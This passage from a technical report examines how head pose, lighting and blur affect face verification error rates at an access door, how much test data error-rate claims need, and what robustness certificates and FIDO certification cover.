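For Maria's door, this may not be much stricter than a limit on the average, since de Freitas Pereira and colleagues found a nearly constant FMR with frontal references. But they tested at an FMR of 0.1%, and many doors need a much lower one.

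Refusing estimates above 24.6 degrees prevents an impostor from using a 45-degree turn, but a 30-degree turn can still succeed. About 4% of pictures at 30 degrees have an estimate below the limit, and the impostor can stand in front of the camera for many frames. The FMR test should therefore extend several degrees beyond the accepted range.

This difference between rightful users and impostors limits what the vehicle methods can contribute. Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability of a dangerous situation, which assumes that the two are independent. An impostor makes them dependent by choosing the situation in which errors are most likely. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate. Khlaaf makes the same distinction between safety, which protects the surroundings from a system, and security, which protects a system from people who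 want to defeat it, and access control at a door requires both.

### Adding pitch, light and blur

In aviation and automated driving, an *operational design domain* is a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Khlaaf gives the example of a car that can drive safely on a highway in clear weather but not necessarily in a city or in bad weather. A face verification system at a door may likewise work up to a yaw of 24.6 degrees only if the head is level, the light is good and the picture is sharp.

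Separate limits on yaw and pitch allow a total turn larger than either limit. With a yaw and a pitch of 24.6 degrees at once, the face points 34 degrees away from the camera. On the synthetic faces of Chen and colleagues, uncorrected landmark errors were larger with yaw and pitch of 20 degrees together than with a pitch of 25 degrees alone. A test that varies one angle at a time does not cover such combinations, even though the limits allow them.

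Dim light and blur can reduce the range further. Suppose that dim light lowers the mean score of Maria's door by 0.08 at every angle, that blur lowers it by 0.05, that these effects add up, and that the scatter of the scores does not change. The earlier calculation then gives a different boundary for each condition.

| Condition | Boundary of the failure range | Largest accepted estimate |
|---|---|---|
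| Good light, sharp picture | 29.5° | 24.6° |
| Good light, blurred picture | 20.5° | 15.6° |
| Dim light, sharp picture | 15.1° | 10.2° |
| Dim light, blurred picture | 6.1° | 1.2° |

In dim light with blur, the door could accept only faces that look almost exactly at the camera. It would need the same strict limit in all conditions unless it measured brightness and sharpness and adjusted the limit to match. Installing a lamp would usually be better. Blur and dim light may also make the yaw estimates less accurate, which would require a wider guard band.

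A risk budget for these combinations must account for how often the conditions occur together. If 10% of attempts are in dim light and 10% show a turned head, 1% will have both if the two are unrelated. But if the entrance is dark in the evening, when people look back to say goodbye to colleagues, the figure could be as high as 10%.

Six intervals of yaw, five of pitch, three of brightness and three of blur make 270 combinations, and most would contain few test pictures or none. When data are scarce, Oboril and colleagues advise using fewer, broader intervals, which give a coarser but more reliable estimate. Durand and colleagues used an algorithm that chose which combination of distance and approach angle to simulate next, based on the results so far. This let them trace the boundary between success and failure without testing every combination. The same approach might work for faces, but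 the simulated pictures would have to change with pose as real faces do.

The list of conditions may also be incomplete. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) describes pictures that rated well on pose, lighting and focus but still failed because the software had located the eyes incorrectly. Such pictures lie inside the accepted range, so a tester who removes them as faulty will report a lower FNMR than the system will have at the door.

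## How much test data a pose-specific error claim needs

To claim an FNMR below 1% for one range of head angles, a tester needs about 300 people who each make one attempt at those angles, with no rejections. To claim an FMR below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 pairs of different people, with nobody in more than one pair and no false matches. Few testers have access to that many people, so they compare everyone with everyone else. The extra comparisons add information, but much less than the same number of separate pairs would.

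### When a test finds no errors

Suppose that the true FNMR in a pose interval is p and that n people make one independent attempt each. The chance that the system rejects none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible is the one at which an error-free test would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n mated comparisons produces no errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the FNMR is below 3/n. A system with a higher FNMR would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without an error. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

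With no errors, the exact number of attempts needed is 299 for a limit of 1% and 29,956 for a limit of one in 10,000. A larger test can support the same limit even with some errors. For 1%, the tester needs 473 attempts if there is one error, 628 if there are two and 773 if there are three. The tester has to fix the size of the test beforehand, because someone who keeps adding people until the result meets the limit will make a wrong claim more than 5% of the time.

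A small test often fails a system that meets the limit. In the invented score model for Maria's door, the FNMR at a yaw of 25 degrees is 0.49%, about half the limit. A test of 299 people that allows no rejections would still fail 77% of the time at that angle. The owner has at least an 80% chance of passing this test only up to about 16 degrees. With 3,000 people and up to 20 rejections allowed, that angle rises to about 26 degrees. The failure range, where the FNMR exceeds its limit, begins at 29.5 degrees, so the larger test lets the owner claim more of the range in which the door meets the limit.

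### Measuring an error rate

Showing that an error rate is below a limit takes far less data than measuring it. Fallahi and colleagues calculated how many comparisons a tester needs to measure an error rate at 95% confidence. Measuring it to within 10% of its value takes about 370 divided by the error rate, which is enough comparisons to observe about 370 errors. Measuring it to within 1% of its value takes about 38,300 divided by the error rate. At the 10% precision, an FNMR of 1% takes about 37,000 genuine comparisons to measure, and an FMR of one in 10,000 takes about 3.7 million impostor comparisons.

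They applied their formula to 62 published test set-ups for faces, fingerprints and six other biometric traits. The uncertainty exceeded 30% of the reported value for 24 of the FNMRs and 16 of the FMRs. Uncertainty was lower for face collections than for most others because face collections are large, but a popular benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, has only 3,000 same-person and 3,000 different-person comparisons. One FNMR reported on it, 0.20%, corresponds to six errors, and its uncertainty is two thirds of the reported value.

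The formula treats all comparisons as independent, so it gives a lower bound on the uncertainty. Fallahi and colleagues checked it by repeatedly drawing random comparisons from three face collections, and the spread of the results agreed well with the formula. But all the draws from a collection used the same people, so the check could not measure how much the error rates would change with other people.

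### Why comparisons that share a person count for less

Comparing each of 250 people with all the others gives 250 × 249 / 2 = 31,125 pairs. If none of these pairs matches, the 3/n formula gives an FMR below 0.0096%, just under one in 10,000. But 30,000 pairs in which no person appears twice would require 60,000 people.

The 250 people can't replace the 60,000, because some people resemble many others. One such person in the group can affect up to 249 comparisons. If one person in 500 is like this, a group of 250 has a 61% chance of including none of them, in which case the test can't measure the false matches they cause. Taking more pictures of each person doesn't solve this. Fifty people with five pictures each give 30,625 impostor comparisons, almost as many as 250 people with one picture each, but those comparisons cover the differences among only 50 people.

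Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of a measured FMR when a tester compares all pairs among G people:

Var(FMR) = 2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

V is the variance of the result for one pair of people, and C is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. As the number of people, G, grows, the first term shrinks roughly as 1/G². The second is roughly 4C/G, so it shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates.

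An error-free test gives no information about C. In this case, Fogliato and colleagues treat the comparisons as G/2 independent ones, the largest number of pairs with no person in common. With 250 people, this gives 125 pairs, and the upper limit of the 95% interval for the FMR is about 3%. If all 31,125 pairs were independent, the limit would be 0.012%. The right limit lies between these two values, but the data cannot show where.

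Repeated attempts by one person cause a similar problem for the FNMR. In the score model for Maria's door at 30 degrees, the average FNMR is 1.1%, but someone the door has just rejected has a 22% chance of being rejected again on the next attempt. Three hundred attempts by 30 people therefore provide about as much information as one attempt each by 100 people. The German studio test had no false non-matches in 41,600 frontal comparisons, which would put the FNMR below 0.007% if the comparisons were independent. Counting each of the 492 people once puts it below about 0.6%.

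### Confidence intervals for the FMR and FNMR

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true error rate in 95% of repeated tests. Fogliato and colleagues checked six ways of calculating one, using artificial embeddings and MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 police photographs of 65,000 people. They recommend the *Wilson interval*, adjusted for shared people. For a measured error rate r, its limits are:

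[r + z²/(2n) ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and n is the effective number of independent comparisons, r(1 − r)/Var(r). Suppose 250 people produce an FMR of 1%, and the variance formula gives an effective n of 2,000. The interval then runs from 0.65% to 1.54%. Counting all 31,125 comparisons as independent would narrow it to between 0.90% and 1.12%.

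The alternative is a *bootstrap*, which involves drawing many new samples from the test data and measuring how much the error rate varies among them. Fogliato and colleagues found that two versions work well if the test contains enough errors. Both draw people at random and use the comparisons among those drawn. But if the test contains no errors, neither will any sample drawn from it, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Fogliato and colleagues advise against two older bootstraps from face recognition research, which underestimate the variance of the FMR, and against Wilson intervals that don't account for the same person appearing in several comparisons.

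The recommended interval contained the true error rate about as often as its stated confidence level on artificial data, but it was sometimes too narrow on MORPH with groups of 50 people, for example at an FNMR of 1%. Fogliato and colleagues suspect this is because pictures of different people taken on the same day may share a camera, background or lighting. A tester who photographs all of Maria's colleagues in one afternoon would create the same problem.

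The paper's planning figures for an FNMR of 1% are about 820 people with 5 pictures each, 400 with 10, or 300 with 15. Each option gives a 90% interval of about ±0.3 percentage points. The paper prints a width ten times larger, apparently by mistake, since the variance it implies is impossible at this error rate. Pictures beyond the first 10 to 15 per person add little.

### Ranking each attempt among all pairs

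Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, proposes a method called COVE that limits the FMR without assuming that pairs are independent. Instead of a fixed threshold, it uses stored pictures of m other people, the *calibration set*. Applied to a door with a chosen FMR limit α, it would work as follows:

1. The system calculates the match score of the probe and the reference.
2. It counts how many pairs within the calibration set score at least as high.
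3. It compares the probe with each calibration picture, and the reference with each calibration picture, and adds the pairs that score at least as high.
4. It adds one for the attempt itself, which gives the rank R.
5. It accepts the claim if R ≤ αN, where N = (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 is the number of pairs among all m + 2 pictures.

With 250 calibration people, N is 31,626. For a limit of one in 10,000, αN is 3.16, so the system accepts only if at most two other pairs score as high as the attempt. The average FMR is then at most 3/31,626, or 0.0095%.

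The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the pictures would not change the probabilities. If an impostor and Maria come from the same population as the calibration people, and all the pictures were taken in the same way, nothing distinguishes their pair from the other 31,625. Its score is therefore equally likely to have any rank, except for ties, which count against the attempt. This holds even though many pairs share a person.

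The smallest limit at which the method can accept anyone is 1/N, or about 2/m². A limit of one in 10,000 requires at least 140 calibration people, and one in a million requires about 1,400. A fixed threshold can't provide the same guarantee with so few people. Khazem's best valid method for setting such a threshold, which uses separate pairs, needs about 20,000 people for a limit of one in 10,000.

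The difference comes from people who resemble many others. Suppose there is one such person among the 252 people made up of the 250 calibration people, the impostor and Maria. The chance that this person is the impostor or Maria is 2/252, or 0.8%. If they match 5% of other people at the chosen threshold, this case alone adds 0.04 percentage points to the FMR, four times the limit, and the calibration scores don't show it. COVE would compare that person with the calibration set during the attempt, find about 12 high scores and reject the claim.

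This protection makes false rejections more common for rightful users who resemble many others. Among genuine attempts that the best fixed threshold would have accepted, Khazem found that COVE accepted 96% when neither picture had a high score with any calibration picture, but only 65% when there were at least three such scores.

The experiments used eight networks and photographs of birds, cars, clothes, landmarks and other objects, but no faces. Across 903 comparisons, the median ratio of the measured false accept rate to the guaranteed limit was 1.001. The usual method, which takes a threshold from the pooled impostor scores, produced false accept rates up to 2.87 times its target. Khazem also tested a stricter threshold, calculated as if pairs were independent, which should exceed its limit in only 5% of calibration sets. The median share of sets that exceeded the limit was 8% with 30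 identities or fewer, but 42% with 3,000 or more, because the added pairs reduced the calculated uncertainty faster than the real uncertainty.

COVE accepted about as many genuine pairs as the best possible fixed threshold in cases where valid fixed-threshold methods accepted nothing. In Khazem's main results, however, it accepted only 1.5% to 29% of genuine pairs. Face recognition networks would probably accept many more, but this needs testing.

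The guarantee is also too weak to certify a single door. It limits the FMR averaged over possible calibration sets, and the measured FMR exceeded the limit in a median of 46% of sets. A door has only one calibration set, so its FMR could exceed the limit even if the guarantee holds.

COVE also assumes that references, probes and calibration pictures were all taken in the same way, but Maria's reference is frontal and her probe may show a turned head. The proof should extend to a calibration set with frontal pictures of 125 people and turned pictures of 125 others. Including the attempt, this gives 126 × 126 = 15,876 pairs, still enough for a limit of one in 10,000. There seems to be no published test of this version.

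### Conformal bounds for different poses

COVE is a form of *conformal prediction*, which uses past measurements to set a limit for the next one. A tester sorts N past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. If the new error is exchangeable with the past ones, it will be at or below this limit with probability at least 1 − α.

This method could replace the bell curve in calculating a guard band. Suppose a tester photographs 99 people at a yaw of 30 degrees and records how far the pose estimate falls below the true angle for each. The 95th smallest of these errors is a guard band that covers the next person with a probability of at least 95%. With only 19 people, the tester could use the largest error as the guard band. But this 95% is also an average over possible groups of test people. To be 95% confident that the largest error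 covers at least 95% of all future people, the tester needs 59 people.

A single error limit for all poses would be unnecessarily wide for frontal faces. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem in vehicles, where camera images may blur at high speed, in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They divide the vehicle's possible states, such as its positions, into M regions and calculate a separate error limit for each. They allow each region a chance of α/M of exceeding its limit, which keeps the total chance of exceeding any limit below α. Using more regions fits the errors more closely, but it also reduces α/M, which makes each limit wider. They therefore choose the regions with an optimisation algorithm that gives more weight to those the vehicle visits often.

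They tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) added a small racing car with a laser sensor and allowed the regions to have unequal shares of α. In both cases, the method predicted a narrower range of possible vehicle movements than error limits that varied only over time. Both papers test the method only on vehicle controllers, not on face verification.

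At a door, the regions would be intervals of head pose, the errors would be errors in the pose estimate, and each visit would correspond to one run of the car. The vehicle method uses only the largest error in each region during a run, so extra frames from the same visit would not increase the sample size. With six intervals and a total α of 5%, each interval needs at least 119 visits by different people.

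The door system has only an estimate of the pose, however, so it may use the limit for the wrong interval. If Maria's yaw is 35 degrees but the estimate is 24, it would use the limit for the interval containing 24 degrees. The safest choice is the widest limit among all the intervals that could contain the true pose, given the estimate.

### Testing many pose intervals at once

Suppose an owner tests six yaw intervals with 299 people each and approves each interval that has no rejections. If the FNMR is just above 1% in all six, each interval has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that the owner wrongly approves at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

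Dividing the 5% among the intervals, as in the vehicle method, keeps the total chance of a wrong approval at 5% even if the results are related. The table shows how many people are needed for a limit of 1%, assuming no rejections. The last two rows use the intervals of yaw, pitch, brightness and blur from the error budget.

| Intervals | People per interval | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 299 | 299 |
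| Six of yaw | 477 | 2,862 |
| Thirty of yaw and pitch | 637 | 19,110 |
| 270 with brightness and blur | 856 | 231,120 |

The same people can go through every interval, so 637 people making 30 attempts each would be enough for all 30 combinations of yaw and pitch. The FMR is much harder to test. For a limit of one in 10,000 in each of six yaw intervals, the number of separate pairs needed rises from 30,000 to about 47,900, which requires nearly 96,000 people. The owner of a single door cannot run such a test and will have to rely on comparisons that reuse the same people.

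If the owner fixes the intervals in advance, tests them from frontal outwards and stops at the first one that fails, each test can use the full 5%. The owner can then wrongly approve an interval only if the first one with too high an FNMR passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Left and right turns need separate sequences with 2.5% each, which raises the number of people needed from 299 to 368. This approach suits combinations of yaw and pitch less well because they have no single natural order.

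Even an accurate system will often fail if no false rejections are allowed. With an FNMR of 0.1% in each of six pose intervals, it has only a 17% chance of passing all six tests of 299 people. The owner should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few false rejections.

A limit that the owner chooses after seeing the results needs a new test. Suppose two people were rejected, at 28 and 31 degrees, and the owner then sets the limit at 27. The remaining attempts contain no rejections because the owner chose the limit to exclude them, so the 3/n formula does not apply. The owner can use one group of people to find a limit and another to confirm it. New pictures of the first group are not enough, because the same people tend to have low scores every time.

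### What more test data cannot correct

All these calculations assume that the test represents the people, cameras and behaviour at the door. Suppose that 2% of users are in wheelchairs, look up steeply at the camera and have an FNMR of 20%. They add 0.4 percentage points to the door's overall FNMR. A test that left them out could record a million attempts without an error and support a claim that the FNMR is below 0.0003%, which would be more than 1,000 times too low.

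Khazem measured the effect of such a mismatch using product images. When the calibration set came from six product categories and the attempts from six others, COVE's false accept rate was between 0.33 and 2.48 times its guaranteed limit. A larger calibration set from the first six categories would not have shown how the system behaves on the others. The guarantee also does not cover impostors chosen for their resemblance to a particular user, such as a sibling.

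Behaviour is difficult to reproduce because people act differently when they know someone is testing them. A volunteer who turns her head 25 degrees on request will probably hold still, while an employee talking to a colleague keeps moving and may also be looking down. Fogliato and colleagues recommend that test pictures include all the variation that the intended use allows. For a door, that means filming people with its own camera as they normally arrive, at different times of day. People may also stop looking at the camera once they get used to the door, so a test in the first week may not represent their behaviour a year later.

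## Mathematical proofs of robustness to pose

No one appears to have published a proof that a face verification system keeps recognising a real person as their head turns. Existing proofs for faces cover either small changes to an image's pixels or images of turned heads generated by a neural network.

### What a certificate contains

A robustness certificate has three parts: a network, a set of permitted changes to its input, and a property that holds for every change in the set. For a network f and a picture x, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, define the property in a way that amounts to:

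f(τ(x, δ)) = f(x) for every δ from 0 to δmax

Here τ is a type of change, such as a rotation, and δ is its size. For Maria's door, f would be the whole decision, including her stored reference and the threshold. The property would be that the door accepts her at every yaw in the permitted range.

A proof method is *sound* if it never certifies a decision that can change, and *complete* if it certifies every decision that cannot. Many methods are sound but incomplete, because they replace the exact set of changed pictures with a larger set that is easier to calculate with. If such a method fails to certify Maria's picture, the system may still recognise her at every angle in the range.

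Each certificate also applies only to one starting picture. A proof for a picture of Maria does not cover her colleagues, or Maria with new glasses. To make a claim about the whole staff, the owner would have to certify pictures of many people, count the failures, and put the same statistical bounds on that count as on any other test result.

### Limiting how far an embedding can move

Most certification methods were built for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of categories. Face verification must handle people who were not in the training data, so it has no such list and instead decides by the angle between two embeddings. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* that a condition already used for classifiers is also enough to certify face verification. The condition is that the network is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning its output never moves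 further than its input.

Simple geometry shows why this limits the change in the score. Let z be the probe's feature vector before the software scales it to length one. Suppose someone changes the picture by a distance ε, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Then z moves by at most ε, and its direction changes by at most the angle whose sine is ε/‖z‖. If the probe is at an angle φ from the reference and the door accepts angles up to φₜ, the acceptance cannot change as long as:

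ε < ‖z‖ sin(φₜ − φ)

The right-hand side is the *certified radius*. With a threshold of 0.35 and a match score of 0.70, the two angles are 69.5 and 45.6 degrees, so the radius is 0.41 times the length of z. That is 4.1 for a feature vector of length 10 and 0.41 for one of length 1. If a turned head lowers the score to 0.46, the radius for the vector of length 10 falls to 1.2.

Paik and colleagues also found that the radius is proportional to the feature length, and they derived an upper limit on the radius a network can achieve. A developer cannot enlarge the radius by multiplying every feature vector by ten, because the network would no longer be 1-Lipschitz. The length has to come from training. Paik and colleagues report that applying a training method to typical face recognition systems gave a very small radius, probably because the usual training rewards correct angles between embeddings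 regardless of their original length. They propose a different training method that gives larger radii.

They describe their implementation as a proof of concept. A certified radius is useful to a door's owner only alongside the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) of the same network at the same threshold. A network that computed the same embedding for every picture would never change its decision when the pose changed, but it would let everyone in.

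The owner of an existing system can rarely obtain such a certificate. According to *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), calculating the exact Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which a network can amplify a change in its input) is intractable even for a two-layer network. Approximations often take minutes per picture and usually require access to the network's internals. Zhang and Sun instead provide a fixed set of altered face pictures that anyone can run through a system. This is more than 200 times faster than existing approaches but gives an estimate without a proof. They also warn that weakness against one kind of change does not imply weakness against another, so a result for image noise cannot replace one for pose.

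### Why a small pixel bound does not cover a turned head

An aligned face has 12,544 pixels. If their brightness runs from 0 to 1, a certified radius of 1 allows a typical change of 0.009 per pixel, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. This covers faint noise, but when Maria turns her head, the edges of her nose and cheeks move across the picture and change many pixels by much more. If the typical change is 0.1, the distance is 11.2, far outside the radius.

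A larger radius would not solve the problem, because the certificate covers every picture within its radius, whatever the picture shows. A frontal picture of a stranger in the same light may well be closer to Maria's frontal picture than a picture of Maria with her head turned is. Any certificate with a radius large enough to include the turned picture would then also prove that the door accepts the stranger. The set of permitted changes therefore has to be defined by the rotation of the head.

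In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) prove robustness to image changes with a known formula, such as brightness or rotation within the image plane. They put layers in front of the network to calculate the changed picture from a single number, such as the rotation angle. An existing proof method then only has to handle a range of that number, instead of thousands of independent pixel changes. On pictures of digits, small objects and traffic signs, the certified ranges were 100 to 1,000 times larger than those obtained by converting the same changes into pixel distances.

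They also explain why testing many angles does not prove that a network is robust. Someone could divide the range from 0 to 90 degrees into a million steps and find no error at 30 or 30.00009 degrees, yet the network could still fail at an angle between them.

Proofs of robustness to image rotation apply to roll, which alignment mostly removes anyway. No similar formula can compute how a face looks after yaw or pitch, because a frontal picture contains neither the depth of each point nor the hidden skin.

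### A proof over generated faces

Yuan and colleagues fill in the missing information with a *generative model*, a neural network that converts a list of numbers z into a picture G(z). Their method, GCERT, changes one attribute of a face by moving z in a straight line:

x(δ) = G(z + δv)

The direction v determines which attribute changes. GCERT finds suitable directions by calculating how the picture responds to small changes in z and separating the responses into perpendicular directions. A model of high-resolution celebrity faces had about 35 such directions. They are unlabeled, so someone presumably has to look at the pictures to find the one that turns the head.

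The method also retrains the generative model so that pictures change gradually along the line. The face network then processes the whole line at once. If the generative model and the face network both consist of piecewise linear operations, they map the line to a chain of straight pieces, and a computer can check the decision on each piece exactly. Suppose the decision stays the same throughout pieces that make up 80% of the line, at only some points of pieces that make up 15%, and nowhere on the remaining 5%. Then between 80% and 95% of the pictures keep the decision.

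The face experiment used 100 randomly chosen pairs of 64 × 64 pixel pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A network took both pictures and estimated the probability that they showed the same person, with 0.5 as the threshold. The researchers changed one picture in each pair and calculated bounds on the share of changed pictures for which the decision stayed the same.

| Change | Lower bound | Upper bound |
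|---|---|---|
| Orientation of the face | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Size of the nose | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes opened or closed, or glasses added | 60.3% | 69.7% |

Turning the face rarely changed the network's decision, but changing the eyes often did. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the network usually does not rely on orientation to recognise a face. This result is weaker than a certificate for every pose, because up to 2.4% of the generated turned faces may have changed the decision.

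### Why the result does not contradict the measured errors

In tests on real photographs, some programs rejected more than half of genuine users at a yaw of 45 degrees. This does not contradict GCERT's bounds, which concern something different.

One difference is the range of angles. Position along the line is not measured in degrees, so "97.6% of the line" does not mean 97.6% of the yaw angles up to some limit. If the generative model learned mostly from near-frontal faces, the line may cover only moderate turns, which most programs handle well. In a separate experiment on how large a change networks can tolerate, Yuan and colleagues used only shifts, scaling and rotation within the image plane, because those have explicit formulas.

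The bounds also count unchanged decisions, whether or not they were right. Suppose half of the pairs showed different people, and that turning one face never made the network accept a stranger. The overall share of unchanged decisions would then be 97.5% even if the network rejected 5% of the turned pictures in genuine pairs, five times the 1% limit for Maria's door. A door's threshold would also usually be much stricter than one chosen for equal odds, so a smaller turn could push a genuine pair's score below it.

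The low resolution limits the result too. A 64 × 64 picture has a third as many pixels as the aligned face at Maria's door. Yuan and colleagues also generated faces at 256 × 256, but they say that current certification methods cannot handle pictures that large.

### Testing a grid of poses and bounding the gaps

The limit of 21.8 degrees on the pose error for a slow-vehicle road sign comes from *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, first released in January 2026. Unlike GCERT's bounds, it applies to angles in degrees. The same work has a proof for a set of runway markings. Both targets are flat and have known dimensions, so a program can calculate their black-and-white picture from the camera's position and angle without any training. The proof has three steps:

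1. Draw the target at every point of a grid of poses, with steps of 5 degrees and 50 mm.
2. Run the pose estimator on every picture and record the largest error, ε.
3. Add an allowance for the poses between grid points.

With a grid step h, the limit is:

error ≤ ε + h (1 + L₁ L₂)

L₁ limits how fast the picture changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the picture. Every pose is within h of a tested one, so its estimate is within h L₁ L₂ of the estimate for that tested pose. The full formula has another term for different poses that produce the same picture, but neither grid contained any such poses.

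| Target | Poses tested | Largest rotation error on the grid | Allowance | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-vehicle sign | 1.58 million | 15.98° | 5.83° | 21.81° |
| Runway markings | over 5.7 million | 24.46° | 6.99° | 31.45° |

Typical errors were much smaller, with medians of 1.7 and 2.5 degrees. The proved limit for the runway markings is too wide to be very informative about the estimator. The grid covered orientations within 20 degrees of a standard view, so a program that reported the standard view for every picture would be off by at most 20 degrees in any one angle.

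The allowance also depends on setting L₁ to 1, which appears too small. With that value, a turn of 5 degrees would change at most 25 pixels of a black-and-white picture. At a distance of one metre, the road sign is about 200 pixels wide, and rotating it by 5 degrees should change more than a thousand pixels. With 1,000 changed pixels, the same formula gives a limit of about 26 degrees. Strictly speaking, no finite L₁ exists for such pictures, since an arbitrarily small turn can switch a pixel from black to white. The large simulated tests could not reveal this problem because their poses came from the same grid.

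### What the same argument would need for faces

A grid proof for Maria's door would concern the match score instead of a pose estimate. Suppose a one-degree turn changes her aligned picture by a distance of at most 2, the network is 1-Lipschitz, and her feature vectors have length at least 10. A one-degree turn then changes the direction of her embedding by at most about 0.2 radians and her match score by at most 0.2.

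With test pictures every 0.1 degrees, no yaw is more than 0.05 degrees from a tested one, so the score between grid points can be at most 0.01 lower. If every tested score is above 0.36, the door, with its threshold of 0.35, accepts her at every yaw in the range. Covering yaw from −25 to 25 degrees takes 501 pictures. Varying pitch over the same range as well takes about 251,000 and doubles the possible drop between grid points to 0.02. The grid has to be this fine because the proof allows for the worst-case rate of loss, which in this example is more than 20 times the average that Grimmer and colleagues measured, less than 0.01 per degree of yaw.

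This calculation begins with an aligned picture, but the access system must first find and align the face. If the landmark detector places an eye on the eyebrow at 22 degrees, the aligned picture changes abruptly and the assumed limit of 2 no longer holds. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows one way to include this step. The method is to start from a permitted error in the pose of a parked aircraft, calculate how far each of 23 landmarks may move without exceeding that error, and then try to prove that the detector stays within those limits. For a face, the calculation could start from the permitted change in the aligned picture.

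A proof against impostors would be much harder. Someone can measure Maria's head, but the system must reject everyone else, including people whose faces nobody has recorded. The proof could cover, at all angles, a list of people whose faces have been recorded, but testers would still have to estimate the FMR for everyone not on the list.

### Whether generated turns match real ones

Both methods prove results about computed images. These results apply to a person at the door only if those images include what the camera will record, or come close enough for a known margin to cover the difference. Yuan and colleagues state that GCERT cannot certify changes that were absent from its generative model's training data. They suggest training the model further on examples of the missing change, and in their experience a few dozen are enough.

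Training on more examples can improve the model's profiles in general, but those examples don't include the hidden side of Maria's face. Many different profiles are consistent with one frontal photograph, and the model generates one of them. If Maria had a scar below her ear, it would be missing from every picture in the proof. The proof also starts from the model's reconstruction of her photograph, which may differ slightly from the photograph itself.

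Images along the line may also differ in more than pose. Yuan and colleagues criticise an earlier method because a face could change gender between two orientations, and they designed GCERT to prevent this. They checked numerically whether attributes change separately and gradually, but only for shifts, scaling, shearing and rotation within the image plane, because true values for other changes are hard to obtain. For orientation, the evidence is their general argument and the appearance of example pictures. The pitch experiments are a reason for caution here, because they gave far higher error rates with synthetic faces than the German studio test did with real ones.

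A developer can measure the generator's error by photographing people at known angles, generating the same views from their frontal pictures, and comparing the two. The proof would extend to the real pictures if they never differed from the generated ones by more than the certified radius, but they probably differ by much more than a radius of 1 or 4. Comparing match scores is more promising. If the real score is at most 0.05 below the generated one, the developer can require generated scores of at least 0.40 instead of 0.35. However, the 0.05 comes from a limited number of people, so the proof and the measurement together support only a statistical claim. The developer also needs real pictures of turned heads to measure the difference in scores, and could use them to measure the FNMR directly. The generator would then mainly help with the angles between those pictures.

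*Physical rendering* avoids invented detail by calculating each view from a three-dimensional scan of the person's head. The road-sign work is the simplest case of this approach. At high resolution, the corners of the sign in its calculated pictures were at most about 3 pixels from those in real camera pictures. The formula can also allow for a set number of wrong pixels. With the sign's L₂ value of 0.1651, allowing for 400 wrong pixels adds 0.1651 × √400, or 3.3 degrees, to the limit. A large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting exceeds this allowance, and the proof then no longer applies.

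The appearance of a head at a given pose is much harder to calculate than that of a flat sign, because hair moves and skin reflects light differently at each angle. The system's owner would have to scan every employee and repeat the scan when someone grew a beard. The renderer would also need data on the lighting at the door, which may change during the day.

Luo and colleagues certify every possible blend of a set of chosen pictures. They avoid relying on a generator inside the proof because its biases can affect the result and the changes it makes are hard to control. Their method is exact for brightness, since blending a dark picture with a bright one gives medium brightness, but it fails for large turns of the head. Blending a frontal face with one turned 30 degrees produces a double exposure with two noses rather than a face turned 15 degrees.

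Blending might work for real photographs taken at very small intervals. If the eyes are 35 pixels apart in the aligned picture, a one-degree turn near frontal moves the nose tip by about 0.3 pixels relative to them, so a blend of neighbouring pictures would be close to the view in between. At one-degree intervals, covering yaw from −25 to 25 degrees would take 51 photographs of each person, and adding the same range of pitch would take 2,601. Maria would have to keep the same expression throughout, or several cameras would have to photograph her at once. The certificate would then cover only her face as it looked that day, in that light.

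## What certification schemes for face verification test

No certification scheme with public rules seems to set a separate error limit for turned heads. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies face verification for phones and for remote identity checks, has laboratories vary the head pose but applies one error limit to all attempts combined. A European specification published in 2026 includes a separate test of face orientation, but its free table of contents gives no angles or limits.

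### FIDO certificates for devices

The FIDO Alliance's current certification rules are in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), version 4.1. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and the Alliance reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. One programme, which has four levels, covers the biometric part of a device authenticator, such as a phone that stores its owner's reference and compares faces locally.

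| Level | People in the error-rate tests | False accept rate (FAR) | False reject rate (FRR) | Successful attacks with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

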